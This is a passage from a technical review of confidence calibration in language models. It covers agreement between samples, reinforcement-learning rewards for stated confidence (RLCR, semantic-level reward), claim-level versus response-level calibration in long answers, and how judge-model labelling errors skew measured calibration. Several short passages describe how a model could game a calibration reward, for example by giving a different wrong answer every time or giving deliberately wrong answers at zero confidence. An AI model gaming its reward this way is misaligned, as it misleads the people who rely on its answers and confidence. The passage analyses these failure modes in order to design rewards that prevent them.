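Claim-conditioned probability also failed when Müller and colleagues applied it to whole responses. Fadeeva and colleagues had designed it to score single claims of a few words, but Müller and colleagues found extracting claims from long scientific answers too expensive and unreliable. They instead multiplied the scores of all the tokens in each response, which pushes the scores of long responses towards zero. One mistake by the entailment model can also ruin the score of an entire response. These results are good evidence against multiplying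 the scores over a long answer, but weak evidence about how well they work for individual claims.

The fourth score, agreement between final answers, is the share of the ten responses that reached the same final answer as the response being scored. Only this score rose and fell with accuracy across models and datasets. Müller and colleagues describe it as well calibrated, even for models whose token probabilities were polarized.

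### Is agreement still calibrated after tuning?

This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models are often miscalibrated over meanings. Müller and colleagues present their result as extending that work from short answers to multi-step reasoning, but Nakkiran and colleagues had already tested written reasoning on mathematics. In those tests, tuned models were underconfident on easier problems and overconfident on harder ones.

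The two groups measured different things. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the most common answer's share of the samples for each question with how often that answer was correct. Müller and colleagues scored every response separately, including those in the minority. Suppose that on every test question, six of ten responses give the correct answer and the other four each give a different wrong one.

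| What is scored | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 0.60 | 100% |
| Each response: the six that agree | 0.60 | 100% |
| Each response: the other four | 0.10 | 0% |

The model is underconfident by the first method, with an ECE of 0.40. The second method adds a group of low-scoring wrong responses, so accuracy now rises with confidence and the ECE falls to 0.28.

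Müller and colleagues use the correlation between confidence and accuracy across the bins of a reliability diagram as their main summary. In this example the correlation is 1, although accuracy is far from confidence in the upper bin. Any straight rising line gives the same result, even if accuracy is always half of confidence. The correlation also gives a bin with a handful of responses as much weight as one with thousands. Müller and colleagues also report ECE and full reliability diagrams, but a high correlation by itself is evidence that agreement helps predict correctness, not that 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being correct.

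The two studies also used different tasks. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately and counted two responses as agreeing if both accepted the option or both rejected it. These yes-or-no judgements make up 595,000 of the 685,000 responses. Three of every four options are wrong, and when a model rejects an obviously wrong option every time, its responses are correct and agree fully. Nakkiran and colleagues used open-ended questions, where a model can give many different wrong answers to the same question.

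Both sets of results are therefore consistent with agreement still being a useful way to rank answers after tuning, when most other scores no longer are. Treating agreement as a probability requires a check on the particular model and task.

### Why a reward for correct answers is not enough

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model writes a solution and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and the model states a confidence of $q$, the expected reward is $p$ regardless of $q$, so the training doesn't reward accurate statements of confidence. It also doesn't reward the model for saying "I don't know", which gets zero, the same as a wrong guess.

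The same reward encourages a model to give one answer every time. Suppose the evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being correct and another a 40% chance. If the model gives the first answer with probability $\pi$, its expected reward is

$$0.6\pi + 0.4(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\pi$$

which is highest at $\pi = 1$. The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining would be lowest at $\pi = 0.6$. A model that fully optimised the reward would have a semantic confidence of 100% in an answer with a 60% chance of being correct. Kadavath and colleagues gave a similar reason for the miscalibration they saw in 2022, that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

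### Adding a Brier term

One remedy is to make the reward depend on stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, their method, RLCR, gives the reward

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

A confident correct answer earns nearly 1, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1.

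It might seem that a model could do well by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The proof that this doesn't pay is short. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of $q = p$, and that expected reward is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability of being correct.

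Some proper scoring rules fail when combined with a reward for correctness. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% has an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper rule can be combined with a reward for correctness if its penalties are bounded and the reward is large enough. The Brier term alone would also be unsafe, because it gives the same perfect score to a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence as to a certainly right one with full confidence.

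They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets.

| Training and confidence score | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
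|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, average probability of answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

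Training for correctness alone lowers the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model gets more answers right. The final ECE is exactly the share of answers that were wrong, and the AUROC is at chance, which is the pattern expected from a model that assigns about 100% confidence to every answer. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse.

Polarized or inflated scores need checking before anyone discards them, because they may still rank answers well. That model's token probabilities were far too high, but on HotpotQA they ranked answers better than any other score in the table, so rescaling could probably have made them useful. In a second experiment, on mathematics, their AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance, so rescaling could have helped very little.

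RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from prompting the model to analyze its uncertainty. A model trained only for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 when prompted for the same analysis, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and used fewer than half as many tokens. On mathematics, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate classifier was equally well calibrated and ranked answers better.

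An ECE of 0.21 on other datasets is still large. The RLCR model also sometimes assigned confidences that added up to more than 1 across incompatible answers to the same question. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar problem on unfamiliar tasks when they trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The model trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion test, where its predictions were also badly calibrated.

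### Rewarding agreement in meaning

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-Level Reward*, found that a model trained with RLCR could give the same answer several times but state a different confidence each time. Their method drops stated confidence and instead trains the model so that its samples agree when they are correct and disagree when they are wrong.

For each question the model writes eight answers, and another language model judges which of them mean the same thing and which are correct. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a fresh sample would have the same meaning as answer $j$. In a simplified form that Yu and colleagues use for their analysis, the calibration reward for that answer is

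$$r_j \approx \begin{cases} \log p_j & \text{if answer } j \text{ is correct} \\ \log(1-p_j) & \text{if answer } j \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If 60% of the samples give the correct answer, each of those samples gets a reward of −0.51, and this rises towards zero as the correct share grows. A wrong answer that makes up 40% of the samples also gets −0.51, but one that makes up 5% gets only −0.05.

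If the calibration reward is used alone, a model can score close to the maximum of zero by giving a different wrong answer every time. In a test with only this reward, the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers very well, but its accuracy collapsed. Yu and colleagues therefore combine the ordinary reward for correctness with the calibration reward, whose weight they increase gradually during training.

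Three instruction-tuned models were trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested on that dataset and three others. The table gives the average ECE over all four datasets.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | RLCR | Semantic-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.073 | 0.175 | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.095 | 0.094 | 0.144 | 0.062 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.144 | 0.047 |

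The semantic-level reward also gave the best ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 for the correctness reward. But it slightly reduced accuracy in most cases. On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy was 27.5% instead of 30.3%.

Here the correctness reward did not make average calibration worse. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues measured confidence from agreement between samples, whereas Damani and colleagues used stated confidence. Unlike Damani and colleagues, Yu and colleagues also penalised the model for moving far from its original probabilities, which limits how strongly it can concentrate on one answer.

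The comparison with RLCR is less reliable than it looks in the table. Yu and colleagues retrained RLCR on different models from those in the original study, adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They counted any RLCR response without a readable answer or confidence as a wrong answer with full confidence, which affected up to 6% of responses on a dataset. Their version of HotpotQA was also much harder. No model exceeded 31% accuracy on it, while RLCR reached 62% in the original study.

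The reward pushes agreement towards 100% for correct answers and towards zero for wrong ones. This is stricter than calibration, which requires only that answers with 70% agreement are correct 70% of the time. Yu and colleagues also used $e^{-\text{SE}}$, where SE is semantic entropy, as their confidence score instead of the share of agreeing samples. For ten samples split 6, 3 and 1, this score is 0.41, although the most common answer has a share of 0.60. The low ECE figures therefore apply to that score, and ECE would have to be measured again for semantic confidence.

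Both rewards also depend on judging each answer as a whole to be correct or incorrect. This works for a short factual answer or the result of a calculation, but not for a biography that gets the birthplace right and the birth year wrong.

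## What it means for a long answer to be calibrated

The usual definition of calibration doesn't apply to answers that are partly right, which researchers call long-form. They also use "long-form" for two other kinds of text, to which the usual definition applies unchanged.

### Three meanings of "long-form"

Some long answers make only one claim. A model asked for the capital of France may write a sentence or a paragraph, but the answer is right if it names Paris. Length and wording distort the sequence likelihood, but calibration still compares one confidence score with one yes-or-no outcome.

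Other responses are long because they contain reasoning that ends in a single result. Müller and colleagues describe their tests as long-form question answering, but they judged each response only by its final answer, so each response again had one outcome.

A biography or a medical summary makes many claims, each of which can be true or false. Calibration needs a new definition only for this kind of answer, because it has many outcomes and someone has to decide which of them the confidence score should predict.

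### An answer can be 95% true and probably contain an error

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, counted about 25 claims per answer when models wrote biographies and short factual articles. Suppose that each of 25 claims has a 95% chance of being true and that the claims are independent. The chance that the whole answer is free of error is

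$$0.95^{25} \approx 0.28$$

although one would expect 95% of the claims, or 23.75 of them, to be true. Someone who wants to look up one fact can rely on the 95%, while someone who plans to publish the answer unchecked needs the 28%. A score of 0.95 for this answer would be right as a forecast of the share of true claims and far too high as a forecast that there are no errors. For a 95% chance of no errors, each claim would need a 99.8% chance of being true.

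### Claims that depend on each other

If the claims are not independent, the expected share of true claims is still 95%, but the chance of an error-free answer could be anything from 0% to 95%. If the only risk is that the model confuses two people with the same name, the 25 claims may either all be true or all be false, in which case 95% of answers contain no error. At the other extreme, every answer could contain one or two errors. The 95% confidence in each claim is equally accurate in both cases.

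*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that when an agent carries out a task in several steps, the product of the steps' confidences need not be calibrated even if each confidence is, because both the errors and the confidence scores can be correlated across steps. The same applies to multiplying the confidences of claims in a long answer. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists confidence over interdependent claims as an open problem.

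Experiments show that one error makes others more likely. Amit and colleagues gave more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, structured tasks such as multiplying matrices, where a program can compute the one correct output. When 15% of the earlier entries in an output were wrong, the next entry was correct only about half the time. This could happen simply because some problems are harder than others, so they also edited the models' outputs directly. In one task, the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, swapping A with T and C with G. Each correct letter depends only on the input, so a mistake in one gives no logical reason for a mistake in the next. They changed earlier letters of the output and had the model rewrite a later one. Adding errors lowered the chance that this letter was correct by about 23 percentage points on average, and removing errors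 raised it by about 12. In a biography, logical connections can add to this effect, since a model that has called Kepler Austrian is likely to give an Austrian birthplace too.

### The model chooses what to claim

Every model answers the same questions on a trivia test, but a model writing a biography selects which facts to include, and that selection affects how well calibrated it looks.

Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to everything it writes. It knows ten facts about a scientist that it gets right 99% of the time, and it has fifteen guesses that are right 60% of the time. If it writes only the ten facts, its ECE is zero. If it writes all 25 claims, the guesses have a gap of 0.39 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 15/25 × 0.39, or about 0.23. The ECE changes only because the answer includes different claims, since the model's knowledge and stated confidence are the same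 in both cases.

Longer answers may push models towards such guesses. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) calls this "facts exhaustion", the hypothesis that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and has to add less certain details as the answer grows. Two competing explanations for why longer answers are less accurate are that early errors lead to later ones and that models have more trouble staying accurate after a long stretch of text.

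The choice of claims also complicates training. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) notes that several answers sampled for the same prompt contain different claims, so a reward for calibration mostly reflects which claims an answer happened to make. The paper therefore compares versions of an answer that make the same claims with different confidence. Amit and colleagues avoid the problem in their tests because each task has a fixed correct output, and a model that leaves out the hard entries loses credit for them. Free text has no such list, so a calibration error for biographies means little unless it is reported with the number of claims per answer and the share that are true.

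### Response-level and claim-level calibration

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, define calibration separately for answers and for claims. They split an answer $x$ into $N$ claims $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and give each claim a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The label of the whole answer is the share of its claims that are true:

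$$y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Let $f(x)$ be the confidence in the answer and $f(c_i)$ the confidence in a claim. The two conditions, for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1, are

$$\text{response level:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid f(x)=\beta\,]=\beta \qquad\qquad \text{claim level:}\quad P(y_i=1 \mid f(c_i)=\beta)=\beta$$

Among answers with a confidence of 0.7, the share of true claims should average 70%, and among individual claims with a confidence of 0.7, 70% should be true. Zhang and colleagues write both conditions as probabilities, but the share of true claims in an answer is a quantity, not an event. Their measurements test the average.

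The response-level condition can hold while the claim-level condition fails badly. Take an answer with ten claims, seven of them true:

| Claims | Outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | true | 1.00 |
| 5 to 7 | false | 1.00 |
| 8 to 10 | true | 0 |

If the answer's confidence is the average of its claims' confidences, it is 0.70, which equals the share of true claims. If every answer looked like this one, response-level calibration would be perfect. But only four of the seven claims with full confidence are true, a gap of 0.43 between confidence and accuracy, and all three claims with zero confidence are true, a gap of 1. The claim-level ECE is 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.60. The AUROC is 0.29, worse than chance, so a reader would have done better picking claims at random than trusting the confident ones.

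The opposite can also happen. Suppose a model writes about an obscure person and a famous one, giving each claim a confidence of either 0.5 or 0.9:

| Subject | Claims at 0.5 | Claims at 0.9 | Average confidence | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 10, of which 3 true | none | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Famous | 10, of which 7 true | 10, of which 9 true | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Across both answers, half of the claims given 0.5 confidence are true and 90% of those given 0.9 are true, so claim-level calibration is perfect. But the obscure person's biography is much less accurate than its average confidence, and the famous person's is more accurate than its average confidence. Calibration therefore needs to be measured separately for claims and for whole answers.

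### What Zhang and colleagues measured

Zhang and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models released in 2023 and 2024, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models wrote biographies of 500 people (Bios), answered 1,140 questions on 38 topics (LongFact) and described 7,917 subjects from real conversations with chatbots (WildHallu). GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia and Google Search.

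The table shows the calibration errors of the three smallest models with one scoring method. A claim's confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same prompt that support it, and an answer's confidence is the average confidence of its claims. The response-level error is a version of ECE that compares average confidence with the average share of true claims in each bin.

| Model | Dataset | Response-level error | Claim-level error |
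|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Bios | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| | LongFact | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| | WildHallu | 7.8% | 11.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Bios | 8.5% | 13.7% |
| | LongFact | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| | WildHallu | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | Bios | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| | LongFact | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| | WildHallu | 6.5% | 9.5% |

The claim-level error is higher in all nine cases, partly because averaging lets too much confidence in one claim offset too little in another, as in the ten-claim example. A low response-level error is therefore no reason to trust the confidence of individual claims, nor does the result mean that models judge whole answers better than single claims. Other scoring methods produced a few exceptions. For example, when Qwen2 7B rated its LongFact claims from 0 to 10, the error was 3.5% for claims and 4.4% for answers.

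Zhang and colleagues call an error of around 10% a significant gap because they expect a well-calibrated model to have an ECE near 1%. That standard is demanding, since even base models answering multiple-choice questions had errors of 4% to 10% in the tests by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense. Zhang and colleagues also reported the scores without rescaling them on answers with known labels, so a simple correction might remove part of the error.

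The calibration of the numerical ratings depends heavily on the claims being rated. Llama 3 8B's ratings had a calibration error of 5.3% on WildHallu, where about 66% of its claims were true, and 26.8% on the biographies, where about 48% were. Accuracy was 18 points lower on the biographies and calibration error about 21 points higher, roughly as expected if the average rating hardly changed. On LongFact, the ratings had a lower ECE than agreement between samples (3.5% against 8.5%) but ranked claims less well (AUROC of 0.67 against 0.77).

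Larger models gave much better ratings on the biographies. The error fell from 26.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 10.6% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Scoring claims by agreement between samples instead gave both models an error of 10.0%. The best of six formulas for combining the two scores reduced the smaller Llama model's error on biographies to 4.1% and raised its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rebuild answers from only the high-confidence claims in five samples. This raised the share of true claims in Qwen2 7B's biographies from 50% to 58%, and by three or four percentage points for the other two small models.

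Bouchard and colleagues ran the closest later test, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick on the same kind of biographies and on 400 questions about science and geography. Claim-level ECE was rarely below 0.1, and they describe their calibration results as comparable to those of Zhang and colleagues. The problem therefore persisted in the next generation of models, though these are no longer the best available. For whole answers, Bouchard and colleagues measured how strongly confidence correlated with the share of true claims, but not whether the two were equal. Their study therefore supports the claim-level figures but does not repeat the comparison between claims and whole answers.

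### How confidence changes through an answer

Zhang and colleagues divided the claims into five equal parts by their position in the answer and compared the average confidence in each. When they asked the models to judge or rate their own claims, confidence fell from the beginning of the answer to the end. Agreement between samples was lowest in the middle.

They suggest that answers tend to begin and end with general statements, such as that a person is famous, and that most samples repeat these. In the middle, one sample may describe the person's education and another a prize. Agreement there can be low because the samples cover different topics, even when the model would state each fact correctly if asked directly.

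Falling confidence is appropriate only if accuracy falls too. In the structured tasks of Amit and colleagues, accuracy did fall, but the average token probability became a steadily worse guide to it, with ECE rising from about 0.2 near the start of an output to above 0.5 near the end. Amit and colleagues then replaced each score with the accuracy they had observed for similar scores in a separate set of data. After this change, ECE was much lower through most of the output but high at the start, probably because a single conversion for all positions can't fit both the accurate beginning and the less accurate remainder.

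### Choosing the unit

Suppose a model writes "Kepler, a German astronomer, was born in Graz in 1571", which is wrong only about the birthplace. A checker could mark the whole sentence false, mark three of its four claims true, or mark only the word "Graz" wrong.

Marking words or tokens shows exactly where the error is and leaves the text as the model wrote it. But a token often has no meaning of its own. In an example from Amit and colleagues, the correct entry of a matrix is 135 and the model writes −130. Comparing characters would give partial credit for the "13", although the entry is wrong. Amit and colleagues therefore score the smallest part that has a meaning in the task, which here is one number.

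Separating a claim from the surrounding text can remove information needed to check it. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of Katherine Ryan, whom one answer describes as a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. One way to test the claim that she was an actor is to turn it into a question and see whether the model gives the same answer each time. But "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has five correct answers, so the model can give different answers without making an error. The full sentence avoids this problem because it lists all her professions.

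Individual claims also leave out the relations between facts. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) arranged true statements into misleading stories. Methods that check facts one at a time were vulnerable to these stories, and so were language models that judged the whole text. An answer can therefore mislead its reader even if every claim in it is true and has the right confidence.

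Sentences keep more context than claims do, but a single wrong detail makes the whole sentence false. In the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims were true but only 46% of sentences were. Sentences averaged about five claims each. If those claims were independent, only about 19% of five-claim sentences would be entirely true (0.72⁵), so errors probably cluster in certain sentences. The comparison is rough because sentences differ in length, and because Bouchard and colleagues excluded subjective claims from the claim count but kept all sentences. Sentences were also harder to rank, with a best AUROC of at most 0.69 for this model's biographies, compared with 0.80 for claims.

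Amit and colleagues found the opposite for ranking, where the finer unit did worse. Token probabilities separated correct rows of a matrix from incorrect ones better than they separated correct numbers from incorrect ones, while ECE changed little between the two units. When they compared numbers or other small units only within the same output, AUROC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.7. The two studies may disagree because their tasks differed, or because Bouchard and colleagues mainly used agreement between samples instead of token probabilities.

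The choice of unit also determines how much each answer counts. Pooling all claims gives an answer with 50 claims ten times the weight of one with five, and an answer with no claims has no weight. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 6% of the answers from Mistral's 8x7B model had fewer than ten claims, mostly because the model refused to answer. A model's claim-level calibration can improve simply because it refuses to answer on difficult subjects. Claims from the same answer are also not independent. If 500 biographies contain 25 claims each, a margin of error that treats the 12,500 claims as separate tests will be too small.

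A score for the whole answer gives each answer equal weight but doesn't show which part is wrong. It also needs a rule for combining the confidences of individual claims, and the best rule depends on what the score should predict. When Bouchard and colleagues used the lowest claim confidence instead of the average, the score's correlation with the share of true claims fell by 0.10 to 0.17. But in a mathematical solution, one wrong step can make the result wrong. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models to give a confidence for each step, with only the correctness of the final answer as feedback. Using the lowest confidence as the score for the whole solution gave better results for individual steps, while multiplying the confidences gave better calibration for whole solutions.

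## Judging which parts of a long answer are correct

Measuring claim-level calibration requires deciding whether each claim is true. A test can involve thousands of claims, so researchers usually leave these decisions to another language model, called a judge. The judge's mistakes can make a good confidence score look bad or a useless one look good.

### Split, search and judge

Most researchers follow a procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set out in *FActScore*. A language model splits an answer into short claims, a search program finds relevant passages in a trusted source, and a judge decides whether the passages support each claim. The answer's FActScore is the share of its claims that the source supports:

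$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

$A_y$ is the list of claims in answer $y$, and $C$ is the source, which was Wikipedia in the paper's tests. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't count. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they nearly meet these conditions.

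Human annotators first judged the claims, at a cost of about \$4 per biography. They found support for 42% of the claims by InstructGPT, 58% of those by the ChatGPT of early 2023 and 71% of those by PerplexityAI, which searches the web. Pairs of annotators agreed on the labels of 88% to 96% of claims. Min and colleagues then examined 30 PerplexityAI claims labelled "not supported". A single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted only 13 of them. Another seven were missing from the relevant pages, five were subjective, and three were annotators' mistakes.

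An automatic version estimated FActScore with an error of less than 2 percentage points in the best cases. This is the error in a model's average score, which is weak evidence of how accurately single claims were labelled, and calibration depends on those labels. Labelling claims by coin flip would give an average of 50%, only 8 points from ChatGPT's true score. When ChatGPT was the judge, it labelled single claims more accurately than a small Llama model did, but its averages were less accurate for two of the three systems. It mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, while the Llama model's mistakes in the two directions roughly cancelled out.

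SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It also uses a language model to rewrite vague claims and remove irrelevant ones before judging the rest. The original version used GPT-3.5, according to *HalluLens* (2025). Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE still extracted opinions and trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims, and it reads each sentence together with its neighbours so that it can replace pronouns such as "he" with names. Annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the judge.

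SAFE and VeriScore also penalize answers that make few claims. Their measure, F1@K, combines the share of claims that are supported with a recall score. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target $K$, capped at 1. Song and colleagues set $K$ to 26 for biographies. An answer with 13 claims, all supported, has a FActScore of 100%, but its recall is 0.5 and its F1@K is 0.67.

### One sentence from a biography

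Suppose a model writes "Kepler was born in Graz in 1571 and moved to Prague in 1600, where he became Tycho Brahe's assistant". Only the birthplace is wrong. The share of true claims depends on how the sentence is split:

| Way of splitting | Claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| Short claims | born in Graz (false); born in 1571; moved to Prague in 1600; became Brahe's assistant | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Claims with their details | born in Graz in 1571 (false); moved to Prague in 1600; became Brahe's assistant in Prague | 2 of 3 (67%) |
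| Overlapping claims | the four short claims, plus "Kepler was born" and "Prague is a place" | 5 of 6 (83%) |

If the model gave every claim a confidence of 0.75, it would look perfectly calibrated on the short claims, overconfident on the detailed ones and underconfident on the overlapping ones. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found the same sensitivity in practice, since identical biographies received different FActScores when different methods split them into claims.

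A short claim can lose information that the judge needs, as with Katherine Ryan's professions. *MedScore* (2025) describes medical claims that lose a condition, as would happen if "this drug is safe for people without kidney disease" became "this drug is safe". *DnDScore* (2024) points out that putting the context back makes it unclear which part the judge should check, as in "Kepler, who was born in Graz, became Brahe's assistant". It therefore gives the judge both the short claim and the version with context.

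*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps details attached to the claim but scores them separately. In a sentence about France's population in 2026, the population figure is one unit and the year is another. If the year is wrong, only that unit is marked wrong, rather than the whole claim.

Searching and judging also add errors. Kepler taught in Graz before he moved to Prague, so a search to check the false claim that he was born in Prague could return passages that mention both him and the city, and a careless judge might accept the claim. A true claim can be marked unsupported because the search finds nothing about it. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results. The results supported 55%, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%, including a claim that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. VeriScore counts inconclusive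 claims as unsupported, so most of its negative labels go to claims that the search didn't settle. A model that is rightly confident in such a claim can therefore look overconfident.

A judge that checks claims one at a time can also miss an error in how they are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes up two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer and a figure in American football. Wikipedia supports each claim for at least one of the men, so the paragraph has a FActScore of 100%.

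Newer models have not removed these errors. Liu and colleagues scored 157 ChatGPT biographies with several judges, including a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. Scores from *TriQua* correlated at about 0.9 with human scores but differed from them by an average of about 8 percentage points per biography. VeriScore's differed by about 9 points.

### How wrong labels change measured calibration

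Suppose a confidence score is perfectly calibrated but the labels contain errors. The table shows the share of claims that would be labeled true at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence and true share | 10% of labels flipped at random | Judge accepts a third of false claims | Judge rejects a fifth of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

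Random labelling errors pull each measured share of true claims towards 50%, so confident claims look overconfident. If every claim had a confidence of 0.90, these errors alone would produce an ECE of 0.08. Zhang and colleagues measured claim-level calibration errors of 6% to 14% using labels from GPT-4o, so mislabelling could account for a noticeable part of this. Labelling errors can also hide miscalibration. If a model gives a confidence of 0.80 to claims of which 70% are true, it will look calibrated if the judge accepts a third of the false ones.

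The effect on ranking depends on whether the judge's errors are related to the confidence score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula for errors that are not. Let $a$ be the chance that an answer labelled correct really is correct, and $b$ the chance that an answer labelled wrong really is wrong. Their formula simplifies to

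$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a+b-1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and a perfect 1.00 becomes 0.90. As long as $a + b$ exceeds 1, better scores still rank above worse ones given enough data, but by a smaller margin.

### When the judge and the score share a bias

A judge's errors do more damage when the same property of an answer, such as its length, affects both its confidence score and its label. Suppose a model writes 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each group are correct. A score that gives high confidence to every short answer and low confidence to every long one can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so its AUROC is 0.50. If the judge labels the short answers perfectly but rejects half of the correct long ones, the measured AUROC rises to 0.63.

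Santilli and colleagues found this problem in common tests of confidence scores. They tested eight scores on one-sentence answers from four models with about 7 billion parameters each, and changed only the method for deciding which answers were correct. Some methods counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, which favours short answers. Sequence likelihood also favours short answers, because every added token lowers it. Under the word-overlap methods, answer length did about as well as proper confidence scores, but it performed worst when language models judged the answers. On 450 answers that people had also labelled, the language-model judges agreed with people better than the other methods did.

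This casts some doubt on earlier comparisons. Duan and colleagues found that sequence likelihood ranked answers better than its length-normalised version, but Santilli and colleagues list them among the researchers who used word overlap to judge correctness. Part of that advantage may therefore arise because sequence likelihood and word overlap both tend to give short answers higher scores.

Language-model judges can also share biases with confidence scores. Song and colleagues found that long, complex claims were likely to be inconclusive, and such claims also tend to have low sequence likelihoods. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to judge answers and compute confidence scores, since the judgments and scores may then contain the same errors.

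### Two kinds of judging error

A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) studied how each kind of error affects comparisons of confidence scores. They surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used automatic judges, but only 14 of those compared the judges' labels with human ones.

They then hand-labelled answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with about 100 short trivia answers per test. They ranked seven confidence scores by AUROC, first with the human labels and then with labels from many automatic judges, which they grouped by how well they matched the human labels. The table shows two of the scores for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. Rank 1 is the best of seven.

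| Source of labels | Agreement between samples: AUROC | Average rank | Entropy over strings: AUROC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.82 | 1 | 0.67 | 7 |
| Good judges | 0.74 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 6.0 |
| Medium judges | 0.64 | 6.0 | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| Bad judges | 0.71 | 6.3 | 0.96 | 1.3 |

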